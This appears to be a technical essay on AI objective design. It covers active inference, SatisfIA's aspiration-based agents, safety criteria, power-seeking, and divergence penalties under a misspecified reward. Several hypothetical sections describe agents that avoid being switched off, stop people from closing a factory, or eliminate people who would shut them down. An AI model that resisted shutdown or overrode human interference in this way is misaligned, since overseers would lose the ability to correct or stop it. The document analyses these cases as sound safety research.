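Risk is the average surprise of the outcomes under the preference distribution, minus the entropy of those outcomes. The careless plan has 0.22 nats more average surprise but 0.325 nats more entropy, so its risk is lower. If the preference distribution is proportional to exp(βU) for a utility U, minimising risk is the same as maximising expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy of the outcomes. This entropy term resembles the bonus in the two-route example, except that it rewards varied outcomes instead of varied choices.

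The entropy also makes risk fail the mixture test. A plan certain to end well has a risk of 0.105, and one certain to end badly has a risk of 2.303. If the agent follows the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the average risk is 0.325 but the risk of the mixture is zero, a difference that no fixed score for outcomes can reproduce.

Active inference normally scores each plan separately, so it doesn't compute the risk of such a mixture. If these are the only two plans, the softmax gives them probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent still matches its preferences. Choosing the most probable plan every time, as some programs do, removes this second source of matching, but the agent would still choose the careless plan because it has the better score.

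The effect shrinks as the designer sharpens the preferences. In the table, the odds in favour of the good outcome rise from 9:1 to 81:1 and then 729:1, which corresponds to doubling and tripling β.

| Preference for the good outcome | Risk of the careful plan | Risk of the careless plan | Failure rate with zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0 | 10% |
| 98.8% | 0.012 | 0.127 | 1.2% |
| 99.86% | 0.001 | 0.335 | 0.14% |

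With odds of 81:1, the agent already favours the careful plan. It would still prefer a plan that failed once in 82 attempts to one that never failed, but by only 0.012 nats. So whether matching is a practical problem depends on what the designer means by 0.9. A designer who uses it to mean "strongly preferred" will get an agent that accepts failing one time in ten.

The entropy term also brings back the problem of the noisy television with its 1,000 random pictures. Suppose the agent prefers all the pictures equally. If its model treats each picture as a state the agent can see clearly, watching the random pictures has an expected free energy of zero, while watching a frozen picture has one of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the agent strongly prefers the random pictures. If the model instead treats the pictures as noisy observations of a single state, and the preferences apply to observations,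 watching the random pictures carries 6.9 nats of ambiguity, and the random and frozen screens score the same. The ambiguity term can therefore remove the attraction to noise, but only if the designer has modelled the pictures as observation noise.

Fully probabilistic design, which Miroslav Kárný began developing in the 1990s, is a precedent in control engineering for stating goals as probabilities. The designer writes an "ideal" distribution over the joint behaviour of the controller and the system it controls, and the best controller is the one whose actual behaviour diverges least from that ideal. Its advocates regard ordinary Bayesian decision-making as a special case. To recover expected utility with a divergence penalty, a designer can take the trajectories that a default policy would produce, weight the probability of each by exp(βU), and use the result as the ideal. Chance events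 have the same probabilities under the actual and default behaviour, so these probabilities cancel and the objective doesn't reward the agent for noise.

### Where the formula comes from

Friston and his colleagues justify expected free energy with an argument from consistency. Agents minimise free energy, so an agent that forms beliefs about its own future plans must believe it will choose plans that minimise free energy. Because the future is uncertain, it must minimise its expected free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) attributes planning to priors placed over paths to minimise expected free energy.

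Millidge and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that agents must minimise free energy in the future, but deny that this leads to G. They take the variational free energy, keep its terms, and average it over the observations that a plan is likely to produce. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, contains the information gain with a plus sign. Minimising it discourages learning. To get expected free energy, one has to subtract the information gain:

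expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

They conclude that curiosity is in the formula "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy.

The robot with two gates can read the reliable notice board or look at a flickering sign that shows one of two random symbols. It prefers all the possible readings equally, so either action has an average surprise of 0.693 nats. Under the free energy of the future, with exact inference, both actions score 0.693 and the robot has no reason to choose the board. Expected free energy subtracts the 0.693 nats of information that the board provides, so reading the board scores 0 while looking at the sign still scores 0.693, and the robot reads the board twice as often as it looks at the sign.

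Variational free energy is never below the surprise, so lowering it also limits the surprise. The free energy of the future keeps this property. Expected free energy, G, is normally below the average surprise by the amount of the information gain, so an agent can lower G by learning more without reducing its surprise. This weakens the claim that minimising G is just minimising future surprise.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future. It is the divergence between the joint distribution of states and observations that the agent predicts and the one it desires. It keeps the reward for learning and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so it covers both perception and planning. But it removes the penalty for ambiguity. If the agent's inferences are exact, the new objective equals the risk over observations, and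 the agent is again attracted to the random television, however the designer labels the noise. Millidge and colleagues see this extra attraction to unpredictable observations as another incentive to explore.

Other researchers have tried to derive expected free energy from a single principle. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) starts from physics and treats expected free energy as a fairly universal objective for selecting "autonomous paths of least action". Magnus Koudahl, Thijs van de Laar and Bert de Vries started from statistical inference in 2023 and 2024, but they had to change the objective for the part of the model that concerns the future.

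Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, remove that exception. They multiply the agent's model by its preferences and three extra priors, and prove that minimising variational free energy on this enlarged model amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. A 2025 paper with the same title had already presented the result as the "Expected Free Energy theorem".

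The proof works because Nuijten and colleagues constructed the three priors to produce the three terms of G, as they acknowledge. One prior weights each plan by the exponential of the entropy of its future states. In the earlier example, it gives the careless plan 1.38 times the weight of the careful one before the agent considers its preferences. The other two favour unambiguous states and informative observations. The priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, so its program has to search for beliefs and priors that agree with each other.

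This answers one of Millidge and colleagues' complaints, since perception and planning can now share an objective. It does not answer the other, because the free energy principle alone cannot explain why an agent should have the three priors. An agent without them minimises variational free energy just as well but has no curiosity.

### What the extra terms do in practice

Nuijten and colleagues tested the priors in three simulated worlds. The first was a T-shaped maze with a reward in either the left or right arm and a cue off the direct route that showed which arm held it. Over 200 runs, the agent with the priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two agents without the priors never visited the cue and found the reward in 48 and 52 per cent of runs, no better than guessing.

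An agent does not need curiosity to look at a cue. An ordinary expected-utility agent that planned to go wherever the cue pointed would find that visiting it raises the chance of success from a half to one. The two failing agents could plan to react to their location but not to what they would see at the cue, so they found no benefit in visiting it. Expected free energy compensates for this limitation by assigning value to information itself.

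The second maze tested whether planning to react to one's location matters. The right goal was worth 1, the wrong one −1, and a safe exit 0.33. A cue showed which goal was right but then sent the agent to a random spot, and the move it needed next depended on that spot.

| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the right goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, with actions that depend on location | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
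| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Standard expected free energy, fixed sequences | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |

Sophisticated inference is a version of active inference that works out how the agent's beliefs and actions would change after each future observation. An agent that planned fixed sequences of actions did much worse. As in the corridor with two doors, it undervalued the cue because it could not foresee that it would react to what it saw.

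In the third environment, agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around them. The agent with the priors succeeded in 89 of 100 runs. So did an agent that had no reward for information but corrected for the false optimism of control as inference. An agent with neither the priors nor the correction succeeded in 4. The reward for information made no difference because the agents came across the key and the door while moving around.

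### The dark room

According to the dark-room objection, agents that minimise surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would ever happen, yet they don't. This is the best-known challenge to the idea that free energy explains behaviour.

In a 2012 discussion with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, Friston replied that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal that evolved to expect food, light and company finds a dark room very surprising, and only a creature that evolved to live in dark rooms would want to stay. In the earlier risk example, an agent with a preference of 0.95 for being fed has a risk of 3.00 if it stays in the room and goes hungry, and 0.14 if it forages with an 80 per cent chance of success. If the designer swaps the preferences for being fed and going hungry, staying has a risk of 0.05 and foraging 1.91, so the agent never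 leaves.

Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the objection in 2020. The reply gives the right behaviour, but only the preferences explain it. A theorist who observes an animal foraging can add the expectation of being fed, and one who observes an animal hiding can add the expectation of being hidden. Minimising surprise is compatible with both behaviours, so it does not explain either. The reply turns a desire into an expectation that the agent keeps even when the evidence is against it.

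Defenders also point to the information gain. An agent that doesn't know what is outside the room has a reason to go and look, even if it has no preference about what it will find. Plain surprise minimisation lacks this incentive, but the incentive lasts only until the agent has learned what is outside. The ambiguity term gives the agent no reason to leave, since an agent in total darkness can predict its next observation perfectly.

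### Four ways to specify a goal

If preferences largely determine what an agent does, it matters how a designer specifies them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) report in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have hardly studied this question. They test it on a three-by-three grid, where an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The agent always knows which square it is on, and its moves always work, but it has to learn what each move does.

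Each episode has five steps. The agent is at its starting position on the first, which leaves four moves. With four possible directions for each move, there are 4⁴ = 256 plans. Only six reach the goal, one for each ordering of two moves down and two moves right.

Torresan and colleagues varied the preferences in two ways, which gave four kinds of agent. Hard preferences put almost all the probability on a single square, while soft preferences spread it out so that squares nearer the goal got more. With goal shaping, the agent had a different preference distribution for each step, leading it square by square along one route. Without goal shaping, it had the same distribution, centred on the final square, at every step. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

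| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, without goal shaping | Sharp drop around episode 50, then usually at least 60% of agents succeeding |
| Hard, without goal shaping | Smaller drop around episode 50, but slightly less successful overall |

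Without goal shaping, agents with soft preferences spent 15 per cent of the experiment on the goal square, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2 per cent. Agents could reach the square only on the last of the five steps in each episode, so the maximum was 20 per cent. The two groups therefore succeeded in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes, respectively. With ten agents of each kind, this small difference is weak evidence that soft preferences are better.

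The drop around episode 50 came after the agents without goal shaping had learned where the successful plans led. They began to give some failing plans better scores, which Torresan and colleagues attribute to the risk term. An agent that has rarely tried a plan does not know where it leads, so its prediction is spread over many squares. Such a prediction diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

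Suppose the goal square has a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares has 0.01. At any one step, a plan has a risk of 0.08 if it is certain to put the agent on the goal, 4.61 if it is certain to put the agent on one particular other square, and 1.91 if the agent is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares.

A successful plan spends its first three moves on squares other than the preferred one, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or 13.9. A plan whose outcome is unknown at every step has a total risk of only 7.6. The agent therefore rates a plan it knows nothing about above one that it knows will work. With goal shaping and hard preferences, each square along the route is the preferred one at the right moment, so the successful plan's total risk falls to about 0.3 and the agent no longer ranks it below the unknown plan.

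Two things kept these agents from failing completely. Variational free energy penalised plans with uncertain results, though not always by enough. The agents also added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each move and chose the move with the highest total, instead of following the single most probable plan. The six successful plans all begin with a move down or right, and their combined probability usually exceeded that of an unsuccessful plan that ranked first.

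Soft preferences caused a different problem for the agents with goal shaping. Moves in this grid are deterministic, so once an agent has learned their results, no plan can produce the spread of outcomes that a soft preference describes. All of these agents' plans ended up with a risk between 2 and 4, which did not clearly distinguish plans that worked from plans that did not.

The most successful agents also learned the least about their world. They kept to one route, while the agents without goal shaping found all six and learned more about what each move does. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without goal shaping might cope better if a route were blocked, but they did not test this. They see the low risk of unfamiliar plans as a hidden source of exploration, in addition to the information gain that the formula explicitly rewards.

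### Preferences as rewards

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function. Someone still has to decide which states the agent should seek and how strongly, even though advocates of active inference often present it as a theory that does without rewards. Hard preferences correspond to a reward that the agent gets only at the goal, and soft preferences to a reward that rises as it gets closer. Goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, which rewards intermediate steps. In larger applications, researchers often give the agent an existing reward signal as an observation and set its preferences to favor high values.

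The conclusion is right about the designer's task, but a reward-maximising agent and an active inference agent do not always behave the same way when given the same numbers. The reward-maximising agent would never choose the careless plan over the careful one. *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which the two kinds of agent do agree.

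One of their conditions is that the preferences are proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β grows without limit. The entropy and information terms then become negligible relative to the reward term. Suppose one plan earns a reward of 1, and another earns 0.9 but also gives the agent 0.693 nats of useless information. With β = 1, the agent takes the second plan more often, because 0.9 + 0.693 is more than 1. With β = 10, it favours the first, because 10 is more than 9 + 0.693. The two plans are equally attractive at β = 6.93.

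The other condition concerns planning. The standard method, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is guaranteed to find the reward-maximising action only when the agent looks one step ahead. Sophisticated inference can find it over any finite number of steps. In the second maze in Nuijten and colleagues' tests, for example, the agent that used fixed sequences missed the cue in a third of its runs.

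Both results assume that the agent has an accurate model of its world, but the agents in the grid were still learning theirs. Sharper preferences can compensate for an inaccurate model, but only if they are extremely sharp. In the example with nine squares, the successful plan scores better than the mysterious one only when the preference for each wrong square is below about one in seven million.

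## The argument that policy objectives avoid proxy-utility problems

Specifying an active inference agent's preferences turned out to be much like designing a reward function. That is awkward for the hope behind SatisfIA's working hypothesis, that objectives over a policy might be acceptable even if objectives over the world are not. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Nobody may be able to write down a function of the world that is safe to maximise.
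2. The harm comes from maximising such a function anyway.
3. An objective over the agent's own policy needs no such function.
4. An agent with such an objective therefore escapes the harm.

SatisfIA never sets the argument out in this form.

### Why a safe score may be out of reach

*Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024), the post that contains the hypothesis, gives several reasons to doubt that designers will find a safe function. There may be no moral truths that everyone could accept. People have argued about values for all of recorded history, so they are unlikely to settle the matter in time. Even if they did, someone would have to turn the result into a formula that a computer can evaluate, and then check that the agent follows it. These reasons don't prove that designers will fail, and the difficulty of checking also applies to any complicated objective, including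 one over policies.

Marklund and colleagues offer something closer to a proof. They calculate how much information about the true goal a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(safe‖arbitrary)

Attainability is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the lowest value that counts as safe, on a scale that goes up to 1. The second coin's probability of heads is roughly the value that results when an agent maximises an arbitrary reward function.

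If those values are 0.5 and 0.001, the divergence is 4.0 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits of information about the goal. That is only half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, and describing one might take terabytes. Any single safe outcome is also probably unattainable, so the designer would need to list perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

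The bound assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular than that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which judgements carry over perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not between groups, and they argue that the requirement is still enormous. It is therefore plausible that nobody can specify a safe function, but their theorems do not prove this for preferences as regular as ours.

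Researchers also disagree about when maximising a proxy does harm. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell claimed in 2020 that, under a plausible condition, maximising a proxy eventually lowers true utility. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticises their condition and argues that two other conditions capture proxy failure better.

Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that score outcomes with "deontological" ones, which score actions directly, as when designers train a system to imitate people. This is close to SatisfIA's distinction between the world and the policy. The drawback of scoring actions is that the designer must know which actions are right, whereas a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.

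### An agent that aims for a number

SatisfIA's own designs are the best case for the argument, because they try to get useful work from an agent without having it maximize anything. The agent's goal is an aspiration, such as an expected total equal to some number. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that buys apples. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so when it has x left it asks for 21 + (5 − x). The robot only needs to get this number on average, because a surplus one week lowers the next week's request.

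In the worked example, the robot can stay at home, walk to the market or take the bus. Walking always succeeds, while the bus arrives before closing time two times out of three. At the market, the robot buys one or two packs of three apples. Before setting out, it calculates each option's feasibility interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest average number of apples the option allows.

| Option | Feasibility interval | Target if the aspiration is 2.5 | Target if the aspiration is 4 |
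|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option gets its own target. This is the aspiration itself if it lies inside the interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval. The robot then does the following:

1. It picks one option whose target is no higher than the aspiration and one whose target is no lower.
2. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the two targets average out to the aspiration.
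3. It acts, sees where it has ended up, and sets a new aspiration for that state.

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples and the robot picks two options, staying at home and walking. It walks with probability 5/6 and then aims for 3 apples, which gives 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it picks staying at home and taking the bus, it takes the bus, whose target is already 2.5.

That target lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the robot's new aspiration lies a quarter of the way along whatever interval it faces next. At the market the interval is 3 to 6, so the new aspiration is 3.75, and the robot buys the second pack with probability 1/4. If it misses the market, the new aspiration is 0. The average new aspiration is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

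This rescaling works because the ends of the bus's interval are averages of the ends of the intervals it may lead to, so a point a quarter of the way along stays a quarter of the way along on average. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer use this to prove that the robot meets any feasible aspiration exactly, provided its model of the world is correct. If the model were wrong and the bus arrived in time in only half of cases, the average would be 1.875 apples.

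An aspiration is attractive for safety because it leaves the designer free to choose among policies. Walking and buying two packs is the only policy that yields the most apples, but many policies yield 4 on average. A policy for this errand has three free probabilities, two for the choice at home and one for the choice at the market. An aspiration removes only one degree of freedom, so the designer can use the other two to make the agent safer.

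*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once, such as ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. For d quantities, the agent starts from d + 1 reference policies. With two quantities, the average results of the three policies form a triangle that overlaps the acceptable region. At each step, the agent can choose any action as its preferred candidate. It then mixes in other actions to bring the average back within the aspiration, giving the preferred action as much probability as that permits.

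These guarantees apply to agents that plan with a known model. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an earlier attempt to have agents learn such behaviour by trial and error, reports promising preliminary results on problems with a single repeated choice but poor results in more complex settings.

The algorithm also involves maximisation. To find the ends of each interval, the robot solves the Bellman equations for one agent that maximises apples and another that minimises them, and it sometimes behaves like one of the two. If it takes the bus with an aspiration of 4, it aims for the top of the bus's interval, so it must buy as many apples as it can at the market. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer acknowledge that when an agent picks an option whose interval does not contain the aspiration, it acts as a maximiser or minimiser from then on.

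One suggested remedy is to replace the two extreme policies with more moderate ones. Another is to rescale the aspirations for every option, even aspirations that already lie inside the interval, but this makes the results more erratic. For example, an agent that wants one apple in total over two days, and can buy at most one a day, would toss a coin each day and half the time end up with none or two.

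### Where the goal gets back in

The apple robot has no utility function in the economist's sense, since more apples are not better. But somebody still chose the apple count as a proxy for what the household wants. Every objective covered so far also takes its goal from some source that a designer can get wrong.

| Where the goal enters | For an apple-buying robot | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
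| Utility term | One point per apple, minus a divergence penalty | Rotten apples earn points |
| Constraint | 4 apples on average | Stolen apples meet it |
| Preference distribution | 95 per cent for seeing 4 apples in the bowl | Wax apples look right |
| Default policy | Shop as the last robot did | The last robot picked fruit from a neighbour's tree |
| Choice of states | The state records only place and stock | The robot cannot take account of a person it knocks over |

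Only a policy objective with no goal at all avoids this, and it leaves the agent behaving at random or copying its default.

When a policy maximises entropy under an aspiration, the constraint can closely resemble a utility function. Suppose the household wants 4 apples on average, and the robot chooses directly between bringing home 0, 3 or 6. The most random policy that meets the aspiration gives x apples a probability proportional to exp(βx), as in the decision free energy solution, but here the aspiration determines β. With y = exp(3β), the average is (3y + 6y²) / (1 + y + y²), and setting it equal to 4 gives 2y² − y − 4 = 0. The positive solution is y = 1.686, so β is 0.174 per apple, and the probabilities of 0, 3 and 6 apples are 0.181, 0.305 and 0.514.

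An agent that maximised the number of apples, minus a penalty of 5.7 apples per nat of divergence from a uniform default, would choose exactly the same probabilities on this errand. The constraint has turned the apple count into a utility function, and the aspiration determines how strongly the agent pursues it.

| Aspiration | Chances of 0, 3 and 6 apples | β per apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.514, 0.305, 0.181 | −0.174 |
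| 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.181, 0.305, 0.514 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.061, 0.211, 0.728 | 0.413 |
| 5.9 | 0.001, 0.031, 0.968 | 1.144 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | Infinite |

An aspiration below 3 makes the agent avoid apples, and an aspiration of 6 makes it a maximiser. A designer who sets the aspiration near the highest achievable value therefore gets an agent close to the maximiser that SatisfIA is meant to rule out.

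SatisfIA's algorithm does not maximise entropy, but it can come close. If the aspiration is 4 and the algorithm picks walking and the bus as its two options, it chooses each with equal probability. The agent then brings home 0, 3 or 6 apples with probabilities of 0.167, 0.333 and 0.500.

The entropy maximiser and the equivalent soft maximiser behave very differently when the options change. Suppose the robot could also order a wholesaler's entire stock of 400 apples. The soft maximiser, with β fixed at 0.174, would order the stock practically every time, because the 394 extra apples make that order e^68.6 times as likely as an order for six. The entropy maximiser keeps its aspiration of 4, so its β falls to −0.012 and it orders the stock about once in 370 errands.

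A policy that averages 4 apples cannot bring home 400 on more than 1 per cent of its errands, because those errands alone would push the average above 4. Unlike a utility term with a fixed β, an aspiration has the advantage of capping the proxy's expected value and, if the proxy cannot be negative, limiting how often the agent can overshoot by a large amount.

### Extremes that average out

When a quantity can be negative, an extreme on one side can cancel an extreme on the other. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out that an agent can trivially meet any feasible aspiration by tossing a biased coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising throughout. An agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate, as measured by average temperature, might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm's preference for intermediate actions is meant to avoid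 this.

Maximising entropy reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the possible outcomes are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, in degrees above or below the target, and the average must be 0. The most random policy gives all 21 outcomes the same probability. The two extremes then have a combined probability of 9.5 per cent, and the climate is at least 5 degrees off target 57 per cent of the time.

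If the standard deviation must also be at most 2 degrees, the most random policy misses by 5 degrees or more only 2.3 per cent of the time, and the chance of either extreme falls to about one in 670,000. Dima and colleagues can also limit the probabilities of particular events, because an event's probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A designer could require the probability of an ice age to be below one in a million, and the algorithm would guarantee this if the requirement is feasible and the model is right.

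But a constraint can rule out an ice age only if the designer thinks to include it. A world with the right average temperature and no monsoon would satisfy every constraint on temperature. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer describe a more demanding apple errand, which also limits the standard deviation of the stock and requires the 5 per cent quantile of the number of surviving humans to be at least 8 billion. This still allows almost a 5 per cent chance that fewer survive. Constraints may be easier to write than a utility function, since each only has to separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones, not rank them all. But a list of constraints can have gaps, as a utility function can.

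### Choosing among adequate policies

Usually many policies meet an aspiration, so the agent needs a way to pick one. The simplest way is to pick at random. Dima and colleagues consider this a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

Few actions are harmful in general, but this is less clearly true of actions that achieve something difficult. Suppose a thousand out of a billion possible plans are harmful. A plan chosen at random then has a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. If only 2,000 of the plans complete the task, and 500 of those are harmful, a random choice among those 2,000 has a one-in-four chance of doing harm. Marklund and colleagues find random behaviour safe because it uses no knowledge of the world, but an agent needs such knowledge to find the 2,000 plans.

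Heitzig has made much the same point in discussions of the project. He writes that unsafe ways to reach a goal may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them, and that choosing randomly among all adequate policies may take too much computation. He firmly believes in choosing between policies by explicit safety criteria rather than plain randomisation.

One such criterion is the disordering potential of a state, H, which Dima and colleagues define as the highest path entropy the agent could produce from that state. This is the state's value under the maximum occupancy principle with w = 1 and no discounting. The maximum occupancy agent seeks high values, whereas SatisfIA's agent is meant to prefer low ones, so that a malfunctioning or hostile agent would have little scope to make the world unpredictable.

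The corridor with a four-exit room and a dead end shows the reversal. Over two steps, the agent that maximises path entropy chooses the room 80 per cent of the time. After one step, the room has a disordering potential H of ln 4 and the dead end has zero. An agent that chooses in proportion to exp(−H) therefore enters the dead end 80 per cent of the time.

Another criterion is low KL divergence from a default policy, perhaps one learned by observing people. The next section covers how well such penalties work when the reward is wrong.

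Safety criteria are proxies too, and simple ones can fail to prevent the behaviour they target. SatisfIA tried to discourage extreme actions in an example where an agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. One criterion penalised targets near the ends of the feasibility interval, and the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days. Another penalised large daily changes, and the agent did nothing for four days, picked two apples on the fifth, and then had to pick six on each of the last two. When the two penalties were added together, the agent still picked six apples on the first day.

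Both criteria failed because they covered only one step ahead. Disordering potential covers every step to the end of the task, but it could still omit something important. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against minimising any of these criteria outright. They combine them into a total penalty and make actions with a lower penalty exponentially more likely. The result is again a soft maximiser, with a hand-written safety score as its utility. The agent uses the freedom left by the aspiration to pursue a second proxy, though a designer may find "keep the world predictable" easier to write down than everything people value.

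### Softer agents and power

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that agents tend to seek power even when they stop short of maximising. He and his colleagues had earlier proved that optimal policies tend to do so in many environments. The new argument covered satisficers, which accept any result that is good enough; quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a default distribution; and soft maximisers.

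The argument works by counting. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. In 18 of them the best outcome requires staying on, so a maximiser stays on.

A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 stays on 75 per cent of the time, the same as the maximiser. In 12 orders, both acceptable outcomes require staying on. In the other 12, one of them is being switched off, and the satisficer picks it half the time. A quantiliser that picks from the top half does the same. A soft maximiser with β = 1 accepts being switched off with a probability of 64, 24, 9 or 3 per cent, depending on the utility of that outcome. The average is 25 per cent, so it also stays on 75 per cent of the time.

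An agent that ignored utility and picked one of the four outcomes at random would also stay on 75 per cent of the time. In this example, the tendency to stay on comes from the fact that three of the four outcomes leave the agent on, not from optimisation. The argument therefore shows that weaker optimisation alone will not make an agent willing to be switched off. It does not show that a soft maximiser is as dangerous as a maximiser, which might also work hard to keep its options open.

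Heitzig accepts the argument for satisficers and quantilisers, neither of which he recommends, but rejects Turner's further claim that it applies to every scheme based on expected utility. He has seen no formal proof of that claim, and he suspects that the counting assumes an agent that picks uniformly from some set of policies, which his agents do not do.

The argument covers maximisers as well as agents that choose uniformly, but it assumes that the agent treats outcomes alike apart from their utilities. A safety criterion breaks that symmetry. In the example, the disordering potential H is zero for being switched off and ln 3 for staying on, so an agent that chose in proportion to exp(−H) would accept being switched off 75 per cent of the time.

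Heitzig's reply therefore works, but it makes safety depend on the criterion rather than on the absence of maximisation. The criterion can choose only among policies that meet the aspiration, so if an agent can't do the task while switched off, it stays on regardless of its disordering potential. Power is also hard to measure. Heitzig mentions empowerment and the number of reachable states as candidate measures, but counting reachable states may take too long in a complex world, so his team has looked for approximations.

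### Modest goals and conflict

One reader of the project's posts objected that the danger comes from conflicting goals, not from maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still find that people would shut it down if they learned of its plans, and getting rid of those people could then be the most reliable way to make the paperclips.

How far this applies to an aspiration depends on what the aspiration constrains. Suppose an agent has to make 1,000 paperclips, and there is a 20 per cent chance that people will close the factory before it has made any. If the aspiration is an average of 1,000, the agent doesn't need to stop people from closing the factory, because it can make 1,250 whenever the factory stays open.

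If the agent must instead make at least 1,000 paperclips with a probability of 99 per cent, it has to reduce the chance of closure from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. An agent that must average 1,000 with a standard deviation of at most 100 also has to get that chance below 1 per cent. A limit on the standard deviation made disasters rare in the climate example, but here it gives the agent a reason to stop people from interfering.

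Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He thinks aspirations may be necessary for safety but are not a complete plan for it. In his view, an AI system's goals come from the tasks people give it, so a conflict between the system and humanity is ultimately a conflict between people. He wants the system to refuse tasks that would interfere with other people's foreseeable goals, and suggests that a human jury might have to approve each plan for the most powerful systems. He expects the jury to reject almost any request to maximise something and to approve mostly aspirations. Much of the protection would then come from people's judgement of the plans.

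### Getting someone else to maximise

An agent can also keep to its aspiration while delegating to another agent that maximises. Suppose a purchasing program, rather than a wholesaler, supplies the 400 apples, and the program gets as many apples as it can by any means. If SatisfIA's algorithm picks this program and staying at home as its two options, it starts the program on one errand in a hundred. An agent that maximises entropy over 0, 3, 6 and 400 apples starts it about once in 370 errands. Either way, the household gets 4 apples on average and the agent has not maximised anything. Delegation is a normal part of the design, since Heitzig, Dima and Fischer allow an action to consist of giving another agent a subtask.

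Whoever sets the agent's aspirations can also be a maximiser. A company could ask for slightly more profit every month until the agent reported that the aspiration was no longer feasible. It could also read the highest feasible value from the agent's own calculations and ask for that. Dima and colleagues note that aspirations can arise as subtasks of a larger system whose overall goal is to maximise something.

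Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a further rule against this could be something like "do not cause maximization by other agents", but do not develop it. Such a rule would be hard to write. A supermarket whose software sets prices to maximise profit is a maximiser under SatisfIA's definition, and buying apples there gives it more business. A strict rule would keep the robot from shopping at all, while a looser one would require someone to specify which maximisers matter and how much influence over them is too much. If the designer instead had the agent minimise a quantity, such as the amount of maximising in the world, that quantity would itself be a function of the world, and the agent would have a reason to interfere with every other maximiser it could reach.

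## How entropy and divergence penalties fare when the reward is wrong

An aspiration limits how much proxy reward an agent tries to get. A divergence penalty sets no such limit, but it lowers the agent's objective when its policy departs from a default. Designers hope that the default policy rarely does anything terrible, and that the penalty will therefore keep terrible actions rare. Whether it does depends on what is wrong with the proxy.

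### One badly scored action

Suppose a default policy takes a harmful action once in a thousand decisions and otherwise picks with equal probability among three harmless actions worth 0, 1 and 2. The proxy scores the harmless actions correctly but scores the harmful one 10 instead of its true value, −10.

An agent with a divergence penalty multiplies each default probability by exp(βU) and rescales. At β = 1, the harmful action gets a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or 22.0, and the three harmless ones together get 0.333 × (1 + 2.718 + 7.389), or 3.7. The agent therefore takes the harmful action 86 per cent of the time.

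A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead picks at random from the top fraction q of the default distribution, ranked by proxy score. With q = 0.1, the harmful action ranks first but has only 0.001 of the 0.1 probability in that top fraction, so the quantiliser picks it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the action worth 2.

| Policy | Chance of the harmful action | Average true value | KL divergence from the default (nats) |
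|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| Penalty, β = 0.5 | 7.7% | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 86% | −8.34 | 5.54 |

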